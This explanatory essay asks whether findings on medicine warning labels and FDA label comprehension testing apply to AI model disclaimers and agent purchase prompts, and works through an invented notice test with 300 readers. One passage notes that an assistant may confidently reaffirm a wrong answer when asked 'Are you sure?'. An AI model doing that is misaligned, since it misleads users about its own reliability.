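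Barron and colleagues describe a similar pattern with cisapride, a stomach drug. After the FDA added its strongest kind of warning in 1995, use fell by 17% among new users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Patients who had already taken the drug safely may have had good reason to think their risk was low, so this comparison is harder to interpret than the experiment.

Someone who has received hundreds of useful answers from an assistant is more like a repeat user of cisapride than a patient opening a new leaflet. A developer can't warn that person earlier, but it can warn people before they first use a new ability, such as shopping, which they haven't yet learned to trust.

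Warnings also become less effective when they are repeated. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed 102 people who installed phone apps over three weeks and saw an average of 4.7 warnings about app permissions each weekday. The share of risky apps that people rejected fell from 87% to 55% when the warning always looked the same, but only to 76% when its appearance kept changing.

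People who accepted a risky app came to no harm, so they may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. An assistant's users may conclude the same about its warnings after a run of correct answers. A disclaimer that is the same on every answer may lose its effect even faster than these phone warnings, which listed different permissions for different apps.

People are less likely to notice, read or obey warnings on products they know well, not just on familiar software. Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* calls this one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings.

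### A product that answers questions and takes actions

Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can explain a warning, or a word in it such as "prolonged", in simpler terms or another language when a user asks. This could help people with low health literacy, who still scored far below other readers when tested on redesigned Medication Guides.

Explaining a warning is different from judging whether an answer is right. An assistant that has made a mistake may confidently say yes when the user asks "Are you sure?"

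Using an assistant is also a poor way to learn its faults. Zhou and colleagues contrast a broken link, which visibly fails to load, with a false answer, which can look exactly like a true one. A user who accepts an invented fact may never find out that it was false, whereas a patient on doxycycline who burns in the sun at least knows that something has happened.

Developers also have less control over warnings that an assistant generates, because it may word them differently each time or leave them out. So besides testing a good answer on readers, developers would have to check many other answers for missing facts.

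Assistants that carry out tasks for the user (agents) need a different kind of warning. A prompt such as "The assistant is about to spend $240 on a printer. Approve?" is more like a phone permission request than a medicine leaflet. It appears when the user has to decide, so they don't have to remember it, and the software can wait for an answer. But a person who has approved twenty harmless purchases may approve the next one without reading the prompt.

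A developer can also limit what the agent can do. A spending cap protects a user who ignores the notice, much as a child-resistant bottle top protects a child who can't read the label.

### Five findings and their chances

The table rates whether each of five label findings carries over to assistants. "Likely" means that the same outcome would probably improve. For example, if plain wording helped people understand medicine stickers, it would probably help them understand an assistant's notice, but it wouldn't necessarily lead them to check more of the assistant's answers.

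| Finding on labels | Where it held | Will it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording improved comprehension | Short instructions that people could see while answering | Likely | Unfamiliar words and vague instructions cause trouble on any notice |
| One page beat four on comprehension, but not on application | Patients who had agreed to read a handout about one drug | Uncertain | Few users may open the page, and it can't cover every use of an assistant |
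| Emphasising major risks stopped minor ones from making a drug seem safer | One reading of a short list for an invented drug | Uncertain | A panel could have the same problem, but a one-line notice has no list, and the major risks vary with the task |
| Numbers produced more accurate expectations than words | Side effects that researchers had counted for a particular drug | Unlikely for a general notice | Error rates vary too much by question and model |
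| Screening questions usually gave the same result as a clinician | A few known facts settled whether a statin was suitable | Likely for narrow tasks, unlikely elsewhere | A check for drug interactions also depends on a few facts, but most conversations have no fixed list |

The case for plain wording is the strongest because it has the most varied evidence. Maghroudi and colleagues found support for it across studies of medicine instructions, and the explanation doesn't depend on the product being a drug. "AI can make mistakes" already uses easy words, so a rewrite would have to help by saying specifically what can go wrong and what to do.

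The one-page finding is less likely to carry over to assistants. In *Influence of patient medication information format on comprehension and application*, patients understood the handouts better but were no better at applying them, and a shorter help page could easily have the same weakness. Most users would also have to find the page first.

Screening questions may also transfer, because users only have to supply facts, as in the statin studies. An assistant can similarly ask which other medicines someone takes, provided that it asks reliably and applies the right rule to the answer. A fixed questionnaire would be safer than letting the model choose the questions.

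Developers could use other comparisons alongside medicine labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lawyers often reason from several analogies at once. Medicine leaflets are a reasonable guide to explaining an assistant's general limits, but phone permissions are a better guide to asking for approval before a purchase. When the two comparisons lead to different designs, the developer has a good reason to run a test.

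### How FDA tests a label

Developers could also borrow a method for such tests from drug regulation, whether or not the individual findings transfer. FDA sometimes requires a company to run a label comprehension study, for example before FDA approves a new nonprescription drug. The company shows the proposed label to ordinary people and asks them what it means and what someone in a described situation should do.

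FDA recommends that the company first list the messages people need to understand. The most important are those where a misunderstanding could do the most harm. The company sets a target for each of these before the study begins, so it can't lower the target after seeing a disappointing result.

The participants should include people with low literacy. The company identifies them with a reading test because years of schooling don't reliably show how well someone reads. All participants can look at the label while answering.

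FDA's advice on writing test questions for labels is also useful for testing AI notices. One of its examples is, "Sally is pregnant and would like to take Drug X." Participants say whether this is okay according to the label and then explain why, since a guess would be right half the time. FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, since people who don't know the answer may pick it because it sounds responsible. "Check with a professional" would cause the same problem in a test of an AI notice.

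The company calculates a 95% confidence interval for the percentage, and the lower end must be above the target. A percentage slightly above the target can therefore fail, because another sample of people might have done worse. If the label has several main messages, it typically has to pass on all of them.

### An invented notice and 300 readers

A developer might test this notice: "This assistant can give false answers that sound certain. Before you start, stop or change a medicine, check with a pharmacist or doctor." The developer could set a target of 85% correct answers and ask this open question: "Maria asks the assistant whether she can stop taking her blood pressure tablets. It replies that this is completely safe. According to the notice, what should Maria do next, and why?"

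The developer recruits 300 adults, 100 of them with low literacy. In all, 270 answer correctly, which is 90%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a percentage, gives the lower limit as:

Lower limit = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In the formula, p is the proportion correct (0.90), n is the number of people (300) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.861, or about 86%, so the notice passes by roughly one percentage point. The results for the two groups of readers look very different.

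| Readers | Correct answers | Percentage correct | Lower limit (%) | Above the 85% target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 270 of 300 | 90 | 86 | Yes |
| Low literacy | 78 of 100 | 78 | 69 | No |
| All others | 192 of 200 | 96 | 92 | Yes |

More than one in five people with low literacy misunderstood the notice, but the overall figure didn't show this because it also included good readers. For the low-literacy group to pass on its own, 92 of its 100 members would have had to answer correctly. FDA asks companies to report results for this group and to include enough people in it for the results to be meaningful. Its guidance doesn't set a separate target for the group, but an AI developer should.

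FDA also tells companies to record wrong answers word for word and ask people why they gave them. Many of the 22 people with low literacy who got the question wrong might have thought Maria should ask the assistant whether it was sure. The developer could then add "Asking the assistant again is not a check" to the notice and test it on new readers.

Passing a test in one country wouldn't be enough for a product used around the world. Maghroudi and colleagues cite research in which the share of people with limited health literacy ranged from 29% in the Netherlands to 62% in Bulgaria. The developer would need to test translations with local readers.

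AI companies could agree on a tested core notice, and each could then add details about its own assistant. The *OMB approval memo* for an FDA project describes a similar approach for an opioid overdose treatment. Outside researchers would first test whether people understand a model label, and drug companies could then add details of their own products and run the final tests.

### What passing the test would miss

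FDA describes label comprehension studies as uncontrolled, meaning they have no comparison group without the label. This is a bigger problem for an AI notice, because many people already know assistants make mistakes. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% of people who saw no AI label still knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% reported seeing a label that wasn't there.

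The developer in the example should therefore put the question about Maria to another 300 people who haven't seen the notice, leaving out the words "According to the notice". If 240 of them gave the same answer, the notice would have raised the score by only 10 percentage points, from 80% to 90%.

The most serious gap is that the test doesn't measure what people do, and a comparison group would not fix that. FDA states that label comprehension studies "do not predict consumer behavior", and uses actual-use studies to find out what people do with a drug. A person who correctly explains what Maria should do may still stop taking their own tablets after a long, reassuring conversation with an assistant. The test can't detect this because participants answer a question about somebody else, with the notice in front of them and no persuasive answer to sway them.

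It also can't measure appropriate reliance, because nobody accepts or rejects any real answers. The 270 people who passed might check every answer at home, check none, or check mostly the ones that need it. The phone experiment suggests that their behaviour could change within three weeks even if their understanding of the notice stayed the same.

The result could also go out of date even if the notice stays the same. FDA may require a new study when a company substantially changes a drug's label. An AI developer can replace the model or let the assistant order medicines without changing the notice. People would understand the notice as well as before, but it would no longer cover the most important risk.
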